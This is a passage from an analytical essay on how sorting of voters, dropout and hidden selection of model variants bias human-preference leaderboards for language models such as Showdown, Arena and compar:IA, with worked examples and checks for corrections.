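On Showdown, $C$ would have to include which of the two models was in flow. In the nudge example, a fan of A has an 80% chance of having A in flow and a 20% chance of having B. Dividing 0.5 by each probability gives that fan's vote a weight of 0.625 when A is in flow and 2.5 when B is. For fans of B, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, fans of A make up 70% of the voters in both rows of the table, and A wins 62% of the vote in both. The estimated in-flow effect falls to zero, and A's lead returns to 85 points.

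As with ability groups, this works only if the recorded traits account for any link between people and their options, and if every kind of person had some chance of seeing every choice set. The earlier example, in which everyone was using their favourite, fails the second condition. None of A's fans was using B, so there are no votes from them in that situation to reweight.

The other remedy, regression, lets the scores depend on the voter. Model A's score becomes $\theta_A + \gamma_A^{\top} x$, where $\gamma_A$ measures how the model's appeal changes with each trait in $x$. Fitting separate scores for each ability group is a simple version. Regression doesn't require the analyst to know how people came to see their options, but the recorded traits must account for all the differences in taste that affect the votes. If they do, and the formula is right, the scores are accurate for each kind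 of person, and the analyst can then average them over the target population.

That is usually harder than explaining how people came to see their options, at least when an algorithm picked the options. On Showdown, the user picks the in-flow model and an algorithm picks its opponent. An analyst can combine the two remedies so that only one remedy's conditions have to hold, but the estimates become less precise.

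### Evidence from travel and shopping

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the remedies on simulated people choosing from sets drawn from 20 items. As the options depended more on people's tastes, standard models got better at predicting new choices made under the same conditions but worse at predicting choices from random options. Weighting reduced the error on random options for two of these models. A ranking that predicts Showdown's next votes well could therefore be wrong about which models people would prefer if the platform assigned models at random.

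They also studied surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work. Among people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83% did. The two groups were in different circumstances, because the researchers who prepared the data had used each person's circumstances to work out their options. For example, they counted walking as an option for trips under four miles, and driving for people with a licence and a car at home. The higher figure therefore doesn't by itself show that being able to cycle makes driving more attractive.

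A statistical test supports this explanation. Allowing options to affect each other's appeal improved the log-likelihood by 85, a highly significant gain. Once the model included personal traits, the gain was 20 and no longer significant ($p = 0.08$). For shopping trips, the gain fell from 96 to 29.

The evidence from hotel bookings on Expedia is less clear. Travellers seemed to care a great deal about price, but Expedia had probably shown them hotels that already suited their search, which left price as the main difference. When Tomlinson and colleagues weighted the bookings using details such as the number of adults and children in the party, price mattered much less. This result is plausible, but nobody observed what the same travellers would have booked from a random list. The models also fitted the weighted data much better, but this is weak support because the weights may have favoured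 bookings that were easier to predict.

In these data, adding travellers' traits to the regression did not remove the apparent effects of the other hotels. The number of children in a party helps predict which hotels a site will show, but it doesn't predict well enough which one the parents will like. A job title or test score may have the same weakness on a model leaderboard.

### Options as evidence about the person

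If people's tastes influence the options they see, those options also contain information about their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues applied this idea to data from an online shop that had no record of shoppers' personal traits. They grouped shoppers by the products they had viewed, without using their purchases, and fitted a separate model to each group. This described the purchases better than a standard method that infers groups from purchases alone.

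Economists had used a similar idea to study whether selective colleges raise their graduates' earnings. Graduates of these colleges earn more, but the colleges admit ambitious students who might have earned more anyway. Test scores don't measure ambition, though admissions officers see some of it in essays and interviews. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, looked for signs of ambition in where students applied and which colleges accepted them.

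Dale and Krueger studied 14,238 full-time workers who had entered one of 30 American colleges in 1976. Among students with similar test scores and backgrounds, those at a college with a 100-point higher average SAT score earned about 7.6% more. When they compared students who had been accepted and rejected by similar sets of colleges, the advantage disappeared, with an estimate of −1.6% and a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

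In a simpler version, they controlled for the average SAT score of the colleges each student had applied to. The estimated benefit of attending a more selective college was again about zero. But students who had applied to colleges whose scores averaged 100 points higher earned about 9% more, wherever they enrolled.

*Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2011), a follow-up with tax records, found much the same. It reports that the average SAT score of the colleges that rejected a student predicted earnings more than twice as strongly as that of the college the student attended. However, the estimated benefit of a selective college remained large for black and Hispanic students, and for students whose parents had little education.

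The method depends on why students choose one offer over another. In *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (1999), an earlier version of the study, Dale and Krueger simulated 4,000 students applying to four colleges that had no effect on earnings. Ignoring motivation produced a large false effect of 0.58, and controlling for acceptances and rejections brought it close to zero. But the simulated students chose among their offers without regard to motivation, as the method assumes.

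Real students may choose the college that suits them. In the 2002 data, 38% of those with several offers turned down the most selective one. Dale and Krueger's example is a future engineer who might earn at least as much after attending Penn State as after attending Williams, a more selective college with no engineering major. If many students choose this way, the estimate doesn't measure how a selective college would affect the average student. The same could be true of Showdown, where people may use A because A is better for them.

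*The payoff to school selectivity* (2012) applied a similar method to MBA programmes and found substantial returns to selectivity, so this kind of method doesn't always find that selectivity is worthless.

Echenique and Olabisi use applications as evidence about schools, whereas Dale and Krueger use them as evidence about students. An analyst at Scale AI could adapt Dale and Krueger's approach by comparing people who had tried the same models before settling on different ones. This would probably work less well than it did for colleges. Users don't need to be admitted to a model, so the analyst would have no equivalent of an admissions officer's judgement to learn from. Applying to a college also takes more effort than trying a model, so it reveals more about the person.

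A user's history also depends partly on the quality of the models. Someone may have tried A because it won an earlier battle and the site suggested switching to it. Controlling for this history would remove some of the advantage A has because of its quality. The analyst could avoid this by counting only the models that people tried before their first battle.

### Why ability is not enough

The weights in the nudge example worked because they used each person's taste. An analyst may instead know only whether each person is an expert. If experts are equally common among fans of A and fans of B, experts and novices are equally likely to have A in flow. Weighting by ability then leaves A's lead at 64 points instead of 85.

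Weighting votes by expertise helps only slightly if ability and taste are related. If 60% of A's fans and 40% of B's fans are experts, weighting raises A's lead to 66 points. Even a perfect test of expertise could correct less than a tenth of the error, because it measures expertise rather than taste.

The same applies when the task determines the choice. Suppose the votes in the table came from people who open A to write code and B to write letters, and that each model is better at its own task. An expert programmer needs to write letters too, so the prompt, not the programmer's ability, explains which model is in use. An analyst could label each battle as code or letters and average the results over the target population's mix of tasks, as long as some people had used each model for the other task.

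Sorting by task is easier to correct than sorting by taste, because a prompt rarely shows whether the user prefers a friendly tone or a short answer. To correct for such tastes, a platform would have to ask people about them or infer them from the models they had tried.

A platform can also avoid the problem by picking both models itself. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside two ordinary applications with more than 46,000 active users. It starts battles at random points in conversations and selects all the competing models. It tends to match models with similar ratings, which don't depend on who is chatting. Within each application, then, people don't end up judging a model because they like it. But users still choose which application to use, and the users of two applications may not be representative of the public.

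### Skipping a battle and leaving one

On Showdown, people decide whether to skip a battle before they see the answers. They know what they asked, how busy they are and which model they have been using, but not which answer they would prefer. Skipping therefore changes the mix of people and prompts in the data without favouring the better or worse answer to a particular prompt.

The effect on a ranking can still be large. In the original 70–30 example, suppose A's users skip half of their battles and B's users skip none. A's share of the votes falls from 62% to 52%, and its lead falls from 85 points to 16. If the platform records who skipped, it can correct this fairly easily by counting each vote from A's users twice, which returns the lead to 85.

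Scale AI is in a good position to do this because it knows its users' countries, ages, education and professions. Its technical report doesn't say how often they skip, though. The correction would still miss differences that the company doesn't record. For example, people might skip whenever they have a deadline, and care more about short answers then.

compar:IA can't make such a correction at all, because it collects no information about age, profession or education. It also loses some prompts before a battle starts. The site may publish anything users type, and Termignon and colleagues report that people are therefore often reluctant to ask about confidential or work-related matters. They are considering asking users to volunteer some information about themselves, such as how familiar they are with AI.

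Leaving after reading the answers is a more serious problem, because the decision can depend on which answer was better. Let $v_A$ be the share of people preferring A's answer who go on to vote, and $v_B$ the share of those preferring B's. Then

$$\text{odds in the votes} = \text{odds among all readers} \times \frac{v_A}{v_B}.$$

If users who prefer A and users who prefer B are equally likely to vote, the platform loses data but the ranking stays correct. But suppose B's good answers often settle the question, so satisfied users close the page without voting, while A's tend to invite another question, so users stay and vote. If users are evenly split between the models, but 80% of those who prefer A vote and only 50% of those who prefer B do, A wins 61.5% of the votes and appears to be 82 points ahead.

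Neither random pairing nor weighting by ability would prevent this, since it can happen among people of the same ability who see the same pair of models. The possible error is large. If 60% of readers vote and A gets 62% of their votes, A's true share among all readers could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. To narrow that range, the platform has to find out what the other readers thought, for instance by asking a random sample of them.

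Users leaving before they vote might also explain why, according to Scale AI's report, Showdown's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, other things being equal. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that something it didn't measure might be responsible. Termignon and colleagues suspect the opposite effect, that people see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. Impatient users may also give up before the slow answer has finished, so that the remaining votes come from people who don't mind waiting. Records of battles that users began but never finished would help to test this.

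## Running the score-adjusted tournament on model choices

Showdown's users choose which model they chat with, much as applicants choose business schools. An analyst who had the users' test scores could in principle run the score-adjusted tournament on those choices. Nobody appears to have tried this, or a close variant, on language models.

The closest study is *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), from the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic valued each task that users brought to Claude at the hourly wage of the workers who normally do it. For every extra $10 of hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, then its most capable class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points on the Claude.ai website and by 2.8 points among developers who connect their own software to Claude.

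Echenique and Olabisi's *Prestige in Numbers* (2025) uses a similar measure, $m$, which adds up the changes in a school's share of applicants between every pair of scores. That sum is a fixed multiple of the slope of a straight line fitted to the shares, so ranking by $m$ is the same as ranking by slope, which Anthropic estimated. But Anthropic scored tasks instead of people, and its data cover only its own models. The case for running the tournament on people's picks therefore depends on the method's assumptions.

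### What to count

The analyst needs to know which models each person picked for their own use and how that person scored on a test. An outside body should set the test, and people should take it before choosing a model and without a model's help. The counting rule stays the same, so model X gains a point over model Y each time someone who picked only X outscores someone who picked only Y.

For MBA programmes, Echenique and Olabisi compared people who took the test in the same year, but a year is too long for AI models because the choice of models changes within it. Someone who chose in January 2025 could not have picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and found that demand for a new model jumps at its release and settles within a few weeks. An analyst should therefore compare only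 people who chose within a period short enough for all of them to have had the same models available.

The original rule also drops people who applied to both schools, and applying it to language models could exclude many users. An alternative is to count only each person's main model. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a diary study of ten people who use several models, all ten had a main model and turned to others as needed. Counting one pick each also fits Lemma 3 better. For two people with the same tastes, the lemma guarantees the only comparison, but with five applications each it guarantees just 15 of the 25 comparisons.

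Applicants add a second school in case the first rejects them, but the people in the diary study used their secondary models mostly for particular kinds of work. Their lists therefore reflect their tasks more than how they rank the models.

### Why anonymous battles supply no choices

The platform picks both models in an anonymous battle, so an analyst can't tell from a user's meeting with X whether the user would have picked it. If the analyst counted these meetings as picks, scores would be unrelated to models, and every match-up would be a tie apart from chance. With 1,000 people on each side, X's share of the points would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points around 50%. The rule would still produce a winner in almost every match-up, but the resulting ranking would be random.

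Treating votes as choices fails too, because the tournament can rank one model below another even when most people in every ability group prefer the first. For business schools, such a result can be justified because applicants may avoid a school they prefer for fear of rejection. But every voter in a battle can choose either answer, so there is no hidden demand to infer from the scores.

The method could use the models people select in Arena's direct chats, or the in-flow models on Showdown.

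### Without rejection, the score drops out

In the original theory, high scorers aim higher because they are more likely to get in. But AI models are open to users of any ability, so everyone can pick their favourite. High and low scorers with the same tastes then pick the same models, and the tournament produces only ties.

If X does beat Y, something else that changes with the score must explain it, and the meaning of the ranking depends on what that is.

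| What changes with the score | What a win for X would mean |
|---|---|
| Judgement of quality | X is better at the users' tasks |
| Willingness to pay | People whose time is expensive find X worth its price |
| Use of a limited allowance | People save X for their most valuable work |
| Employer | Employers of high scorers buy X |
| Tasks or tastes | X suits what high scorers do or like |

### Judgement of quality

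Better judgement is the most promising replacement for admission. Let $q$ be X's advantage in quality over Y, and let $a(s)$ be how clearly someone with score $s$ perceives it. Let $b$ be a pull towards one model that has nothing to do with quality, such as a famous name or a default setting. Then suppose that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{picks X})}{P(\text{picks Y})} = a(s)\,q + b.$$

If $a(s)$ rises with the score, X's share rises with the score when X is better and falls when X is worse. The pull $b$ doesn't affect this if it is equally strong for everyone. The tournament can therefore put the better model first even when most people, including most high scorers, pick the worse one. A majority vote or a comparison within ability groups would get the order wrong in that case.

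The tournament's weak point is its assumption that factors such as a model's fame influence everyone equally. Suppose X and Y are equally good, but Y is better known. High scorers ignore the name and split 50–50 between X and Y, while low scorers favor the better-known model and split 20–80. With 100 people in each group, X gets $50 \times 80 = 4{,}000$ points and Y gets $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$, so X wins by four to one because it is less well known.

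High scorers may also copy their choices from experts or leaderboards. One participant in the diary study relied on expert opinion to decide when to reconsider a model, saying "I can never know better than those AI researchers". If high scorers read Arena's leaderboard before choosing, the tournament would partly reproduce Arena's ranking, just as MBA applicants' choices may reproduce the *US News* ranking.

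The difference in judgement between experts and ordinary users may also be small. *VisionArena* (2024) compares the votes of users in an arena for models that can interpret images with those of PhD students. On a sample of 100 battles, leaving out ties, users agreed with the students 72% of the time and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of around five points, so the sample is too small to establish a gap. If 77% of high scorers and 72% of low scorers picked the better of two models, a study would need about 600 people in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. The gap could be wider if people choose after weeks of use, when skilled users have had time to discover mistakes that a single answer doesn't reveal.

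### Price, usage limits and employers

Price can act like an admission threshold. Suppose X costs $20 a month more than Y and saves one more hour of work. The extra hour justifies the price for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, but not for someone whose time is worth $15. If wages rise with test scores, high scorers pick X, and the tournament correctly ranks the better model first.

Skill can also reduce the value of a better model. Suppose X solves 90% of programming problems and Y solves 70%, and X costs $3 more per problem. An expert can fix a failed answer in 10 minutes, while a novice needs two hours. X therefore saves the expert an average of two minutes per problem, worth $2 at $60 an hour, and the novice 24 minutes, worth $6 at $15 an hour. The novice should buy X and the expert should buy Y, so the tournament would rank the worse model first. Business schools don't have this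 problem, because a higher score always improves the chance of getting in.

It is also unclear how much prices influence which models people use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. This comparison is between different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show how users would react if one model became cheaper. Fradkin points out that measuring that requires changes in the price of the same model.

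The tournament's result would be hard to interpret for one pair of models in Fradkin's data. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million tokens, against $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark, against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Claude still had more traffic, although Gemini had only just come out and its free version had usage limits. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. If skilled programmers favour a tool that works best with Claude, Claude will win the tournament whether or not it is the better model.

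Models are free to everyone on Showdown, so price, one possible substitute for the admission threshold, cannot separate high scorers from low scorers. Free access also makes any effect of judgement easier to find, because income doesn't determine which models people can use.

Usage limits give people a reason to choose models carefully even when each question costs nothing extra. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic suggests that some people may use a cheaper model for simple tasks to avoid reaching their limit.

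With limits, scoring the task makes more sense than scoring the person. X would then beat Y if people brought X their more valuable tasks. This ranking would measure which model people trust with important work, but they may have learned which one to trust from the company's price list.

People's choice of model also varies with the product they are using. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. By comparison, at 1.5 percentage points per $10, raising the value of a task by $50 an hour would add only 7.5 points to Opus's share on Claude.ai. An analyst should therefore compare picks within one product, because a ranking that combined products would largely reflect which ones people use.

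The tournament should exclude choices that employers make for their staff. If a bank buys model X and a supermarket chain buys model Y, and the bank's staff score higher, X wins even though no employee chose it. The analyst could treat each employer as a single user, but would then need a test score for each employer.

### The same picks with opposite meanings

Suppose 200 people pick between X and Y:

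| | Pick X | Pick Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers | 60 | 40 |
| 100 low scorers | 20 | 80 |

The higher scorer picked X and the lower scorer picked Y in $60 \times 80 = 4{,}800$ pairs. The reverse happened in $40 \times 20 = 800$ pairs. X wins by six to one, although 120 of the 200 people picked Y.

This result is right if everyone has the same task and high scorers are better at judging the models. Suppose all 200 people are fixing errors in similar programs, and Y's fame gives it a four-to-one advantage among people who can't tell the models apart. Low scorers can't tell them apart, so they split 20–80. Y's fame influences high scorers just as much, but they also notice that X's corrections work more often, which multiplies their odds of picking X by six and produces their 60–40 split. X is therefore the better model, even though most people picked Y. Averaging the two ability groups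 would still put Y first unless high scorers made up more than three quarters of the target population.

The same picks can also arise when high and low scorers simply have different tasks:

| | Code: pick X | Code: pick Y | Letters: pick X | Letters: pick Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers | 60 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 low scorers | 20 | 5 | 0 | 75 |

Here, people who write code pick X by four to one whatever their score, and people who write letters always pick Y. High scorers favour X only because more of them write code. If the analyst counts pairs among the coders alone, each model gets 300 points ($60 \times 5$ for X and $15 \times 20$ for Y). Among the 100 letter writers, neither model gets any, because none of them picked X. X's six-to-one win therefore disappears when the analyst compares only people with the same task. Recommending X because of that win would have been bad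 advice for the letter writers.

Each group's totals are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a record of the tasks. Even that record may be too coarse, since doctors and other people ask different medical questions.

Real users often differ in their tasks and tastes. Gu and colleagues found that problem solving made up 71% of software engineers' use of Scale's chat application but only 52% of use by people in engineering and science, although both groups would probably do well on a mathematics test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat users, reports that Claude led for technical tasks, ChatGPT for learning and communication, and Gemini for content creation. Grok's users said they chose it mainly for its censorship policy. Only 26 people rated that reason, but if views on censorship vary with test scores, they will affect Grok's place in the tournament.

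Fradkin's data also suggest that some models barely compete. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, usage of its predecessor fell, but usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did not visibly change. If Claude's users and DeepSeek's users want different things, a match-up between the two models compares their audiences.

### What existing data can support

The usage data that OpenRouter publishes can't be used for the tournament because they don't identify individual people or include their test scores. Fradkin collected daily token counts for 296 models and weekly usage for the largest public apps. Two programming apps, Cline and Roo Code, accounted for 79% of the tokens among the ten largest apps that Fradkin lists. Token counts also give the most weight to the heaviest users, whereas the tournament should count each person once.

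Showdown is a better source because Scale AI knows which models each user picks and has their résumé. The picks differ from the votes. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 was the most used model, but GPT-5 Chat ranked 44 points above it in the votes. Users may have stayed with the older GPT-4.1 out of habit. Such a habit would not affect the tournament if it were equally strong at every score. The safest picks to count are again those made before a user's first battle.

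The closest thing to a score in Scale's data is education, which has four ordered levels. About 31% of pairs of users would be at the same level, so the tournament would ignore them. More seriously, the "College" level covers only current students, so a higher level partly reflects greater age. Gu reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50. If picks vary with age as these votes do, a tournament based on education would reward models for appealing to older people.

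An analyst might instead measure ability by how well people do when they work with a model, but using models may itself improve that score. Anthropic, using Claude to judge success, found that conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often for people who had joined at least six months earlier. Among people doing the same narrow task, the difference was about three points. Practice could explain the difference, but so could early users being more skilled or dissatisfied users leaving. A better model might also gain points in the tournament by raising its own users' ability scores, whereas business schools did not affect their applicants' GMAT scores.

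### The best case for trying it

The most suitable setting would be a large company whose programmers all do similar work. Each would take an independent programming test without AI, then choose freely among the same models. Everyone would have the same monthly allowance, and stronger models would use it up faster, so programmers who chose them could make fewer requests. The company would not set a default model or recommend one.

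For each programmer, the analyst would need the test score, the date of each pick, the models on offer, their cost against the allowance, and a description of the task. It would also help to know which models each programmer had heard of and whether they had read a leaderboard. With 2,000 programmers spread evenly over ten models, each match-up would involve about 400 people. A model would need around 56% of the points to be two standard errors ahead of a rival.

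The analyst would also need separate evidence that skilled programmers gain more from a stronger model, or at least recognise its quality better. If novices gain more because they can't fix a model's mistakes, the allowance could push the ranking in the wrong direction.

A company with all this information could also ask its best programmers to vote in anonymous battles between random pairs of models. Hiding the names removes the brand's influence without assuming it affects everyone equally. The score-adjusted tournament is more useful when a short battle can't measure what matters, such as a model's reliability over a month of work on a large program, and the company is unwilling to assign models at random for that long.

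## Testing whether an adjustment has removed sorting bias

An adjustment can change a ranking a lot without making it more accurate. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. To test whether such changes are improvements, *What Wins a Vote?* compared rankings from compar:IA's published votes with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. Controlling for formatting slightly reduced agreement with all seven, but each reduction could be due to chance.

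Adjusting for ability carries the same risk, and the gaps between scores can change simply because of how win rates average. Four checks give better evidence that the adjustment has removed sorting bias than the size of the change does.

### Does ability predict which models people judge?

The analyst first counts how often each ability group judged each pair of models. On a site like Showdown, the analyst also splits these counts by which of the two models was in flow. If all groups judged the same pairs equally often, there is no sorting on that measure of ability, so the adjustment has nothing to correct.

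The counts should compare people who voted in the same week. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and the available models changed over the same period. Pooled data would therefore show Russian speakers judging newer models than other people did, even though no voter chose a model.

To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can shuffle the ability labels among the people who voted in a given week, recount, and repeat this a thousand times. Sorting is likely if the real counts are more uneven than 95% of the shuffled ones. The analyst should shuffle the labels among people rather than battles, because one person's battles often involve the same in-flow model.

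With enough votes, even a trivial difference will stand out, so its size matters too. Suppose A and B have each faced C, and experts make up a share $s_A$ of A's voters and $s_B$ of B's. If experts are $d$ percentage points more likely than novices to prefer either model to C, sorting changes the difference between the two win rates by

$$(s_A - s_B) \times d.$$

With shares of 52% and 48% and a $d$ of 20 percentage points, the error is 0.8 percentage points, or about 6 Arena points between evenly matched models. The formula also shows that sorting on ability causes no error if ability has no effect on votes.

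Poor measurement can hide sorting. Suppose a site identifies good judges with the three-question test described earlier, which misclassifies 35% of people. If the true share of good judges differs by 10 percentage points between A's voters and B's, the measured share will differ by only 3 points.

An analyst who weights the votes should repeat the count with the weights. The groups should now match on the recorded trait. If they don't, there is probably a mistake in the code or a group with almost no votes. A match shows only that the weights have balanced that trait.

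Some sites can't run this check. compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, as Termignon and colleagues explain, so it can't attach an ability score to a user.

### Comparing the result with random battles

If a site also runs some battles between randomly drawn models, the analyst can set these aside and fit three rankings: one from the user-picked battles without adjustment, one from the same battles with it, and one from the random battles. The adjustment passes if it brings the user-picked ranking closer to the random one.

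Suppose A leads B by 85 points before the adjustment and by 40 after it. If 1,000 decisive votes from random battles show a lead of 45 points, plus or minus 22, the adjustment has probably worked. With 100 such votes, the margin of error would be 68 points, and the result would be consistent with a lead of either 40 or 85. If the random battles instead show a lead close to 85 points, the adjustment has removed a real preference, as Showdown's in-flow term can.

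Both kinds of battle should come from the same people, in the same weeks, with the same mix of prompts. The weight given to each pair of models also matters, because when votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the fitted scores depend on which prompts and pairs appear most often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore defines its target as the best-fitting scores for a fixed mix of prompts, with every pair of models weighted equally. Without a common target, the two rankings could differ even if neither is biased.

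The cleanest way to get comparable battles is to choose the type of battle at random. Whenever Showdown is about to offer a battle, it could use two random models with 10% probability and the in-flow model otherwise.

compar:IA already has both kinds of battle. Of the 137,293 decisive French votes in *What Wins a Vote?*, 72% came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users selected. The paper estimates the effect of bold text on the random pairs alone and gets almost the same answer as for all votes (20% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, against 19%). It doesn't compare the rankings from the two kinds of battle, although roughly 26,000 user-picked votes would be enough for a rough comparison. Even then, a difference could arise because different people choose to pick their own pairs, and the data contain no user identifiers to rule this out.

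Two other tests are easier but work poorly. Predicting further votes on models that users chose themselves doesn't help, because those votes contain the same sorting. Agreement with a benchmark is hard to interpret, because benchmarks measure something other than preference. In the compar:IA comparison, even the broadest benchmark left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium.

A site with enough random battles to rank every model should use those battles alone for its ranking. Comparing adjusted results with results from random battles is most useful when there are enough random battles to test the adjustment but too few to rank every model.

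### Following the same person

Comparing votes by the same person removes the effect of any trait of theirs that stays constant, even if no one has measured it. Chen and colleagues used this idea to find out why Arena's voters became harsher.

Their data covered 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, which the makers had published as fixed versions. They estimated

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_p + \beta t + \varepsilon,$$

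where the outcome is 1 if the voter rejected both answers, $t$ is the number of months since May 2023, and $\alpha_p$ is a separate constant for each pair. The constants absorb how good the two models are, so $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed. The rise of 1.71 percentage points a month could still have come from harsher people replacing more lenient ones. To test this, they added a constant for each voter, and then one for each combination of voter and pair.

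| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair | 1.71 points | 1,260,967 |
| Same pair, with a constant for each voter | 1.90 points | 365,074 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points | 11,642 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 344,524 |

The rise persists in the second and third rows, where it would have disappeared if turnover explained it, so individual voters became harsher. Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. The third row is the strictest comparison, but it uses less than 1% of the votes, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 3.6 points. The log also identifies voters only by network address.

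Preferences between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024 the higher-rated model won 66.5% of decisive votes, with no trend. The 95% interval for the total change between January and August extends 1.9 percentage points in either direction, or about 15 Arena points for a typical pair. Over the same period, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. The higher-rated model's share of decisive votes was less stable in 2023. It dropped by as much as 9 percentage points in the early months, when there were few votes, and then settled 4 to 6 points below its starting level.

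Rising standards therefore have little effect on a ranking based on decisive votes, but they have more effect if a site counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, because such votes pull scores together. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 71% to 56% of all votes, roughly as they did in 2024. The measured gap shrinks from 83 points to 65, even though people prefer the same answers as before.

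Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for this drift. For each of 18 unchanged models, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This is good evidence that the correction works, because the model's own votes could not have influenced it.

None of this shows whether ability affects the ranking. The voting log has no measure of ability, and the comparisons within voters cover only "both are bad" votes, not which model people preferred. The flat share in 2024 is also an average over many pairs, so it might not have moved even if an influx of programmers had helped some of the stronger models and hurt others.

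An analyst could apply the same idea to sorting by finding people who judged both A and B against C, and taking one vote on A and one on B from each person. In the earlier reversal, novices cast most of the votes on A and experts cast most of the votes on B, but in both groups B beat C five percentage points more often than A did. The votes of people who had judged both models would show B ahead without any ability labels. The analyst would need about 600 such people for a five-point difference to reach two standard errors. If their votes disagree with the adjusted ranking, the adjustment has probably missed a trait that matters.

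However, the people who stay long enough to judge both models may be unusual. They may also bring different tasks to each battle. If someone uses A for code and B for letters, the comparison is unfair even though the same person judged both.

### How strong would a missing trait have to be?

An analyst can work out how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to overturn the result, though no check can rule out every such trait. Chen and colleagues did this with a method by the economist Emily Oster, which uses the effect of measured traits to judge the possible effect of unmeasured ones. They were concerned that people might have started asking harder questions. Controlling for the language, difficulty and other recorded features of the prompts lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points.

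Write $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ for the estimates without and with these controls, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the share of the variation in votes that each model explains. The estimate after allowing for unmeasured features is approximately

$$\beta^* = \beta_1 - \delta\,(\beta_0 - \beta_1)\,\frac{R_{\max} - R_1}{R_1 - R_0}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the share that a complete set of controls would explain, and $\delta$ is how strongly the unmeasured features are related to the passage of time relative to the measured ones. $R_0$ is 0.001 and $R_1$ is 0.020. With Oster's suggested $R_{\max}$ of 1.3 times $R_1$, unmeasured features would have to be 36 times as strongly related to time as the measured ones to account for the whole rise.

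That number depends heavily on a guess about how much of the variation complete controls could explain. If they could explain 10%, the number drops from 36 to 2.7, and at 23% it drops to 1. A single vote is hard to predict, so 23% may be unrealistic, but nobody knows the right figure. Also, the measured features describe prompts, so we can learn little about voters' ability from the result.

For a ranking, the formula for the effect of sorting is a simpler way to calculate how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to cancel a model's lead. Suppose that after adjustment, B beats C in 75% of votes and A beats C in 70%. A trait could account for B's five-point lead if it were 25 percentage points more common among B's voters than among A's and raised support for both models against C by 20 points (0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05).

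Whether that is plausible depends on the trait. Profession typically shifts votes on Showdown by about two percentage points, which would not be enough even if A's and B's voters came from entirely different professions. A strong taste could easily be enough. If people with it were 60 points more likely to prefer either model to C, the taste would only need to be 8 or 9 points more common among A's voters than among B's.

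### Private testing and retired models

A ranking can pass all four checks and still be wrong for reasons unrelated to voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, written partly by employees of Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as quality.

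The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena's leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its best score. With margins like these, choosing the better of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 gains a little over 20.

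More votes reduce the gain. Arena put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive after release. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are much larger, at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and 100 points for ten in another. Arena's objection to these figures is fair, because they depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. If the variants do differ, testing also helps the company find a better model, which is legitimate. Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

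Outsiders rarely know how many variants of a model a company tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many a company could have tried before a published lead would no longer be statistically significant. The paper reports a curve instead of a single number because the answer depends on how similar the variants' scores are. Near-identical variants give a company fewer chances to get a high score by luck. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores, 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically significant even assuming no hidden variants.

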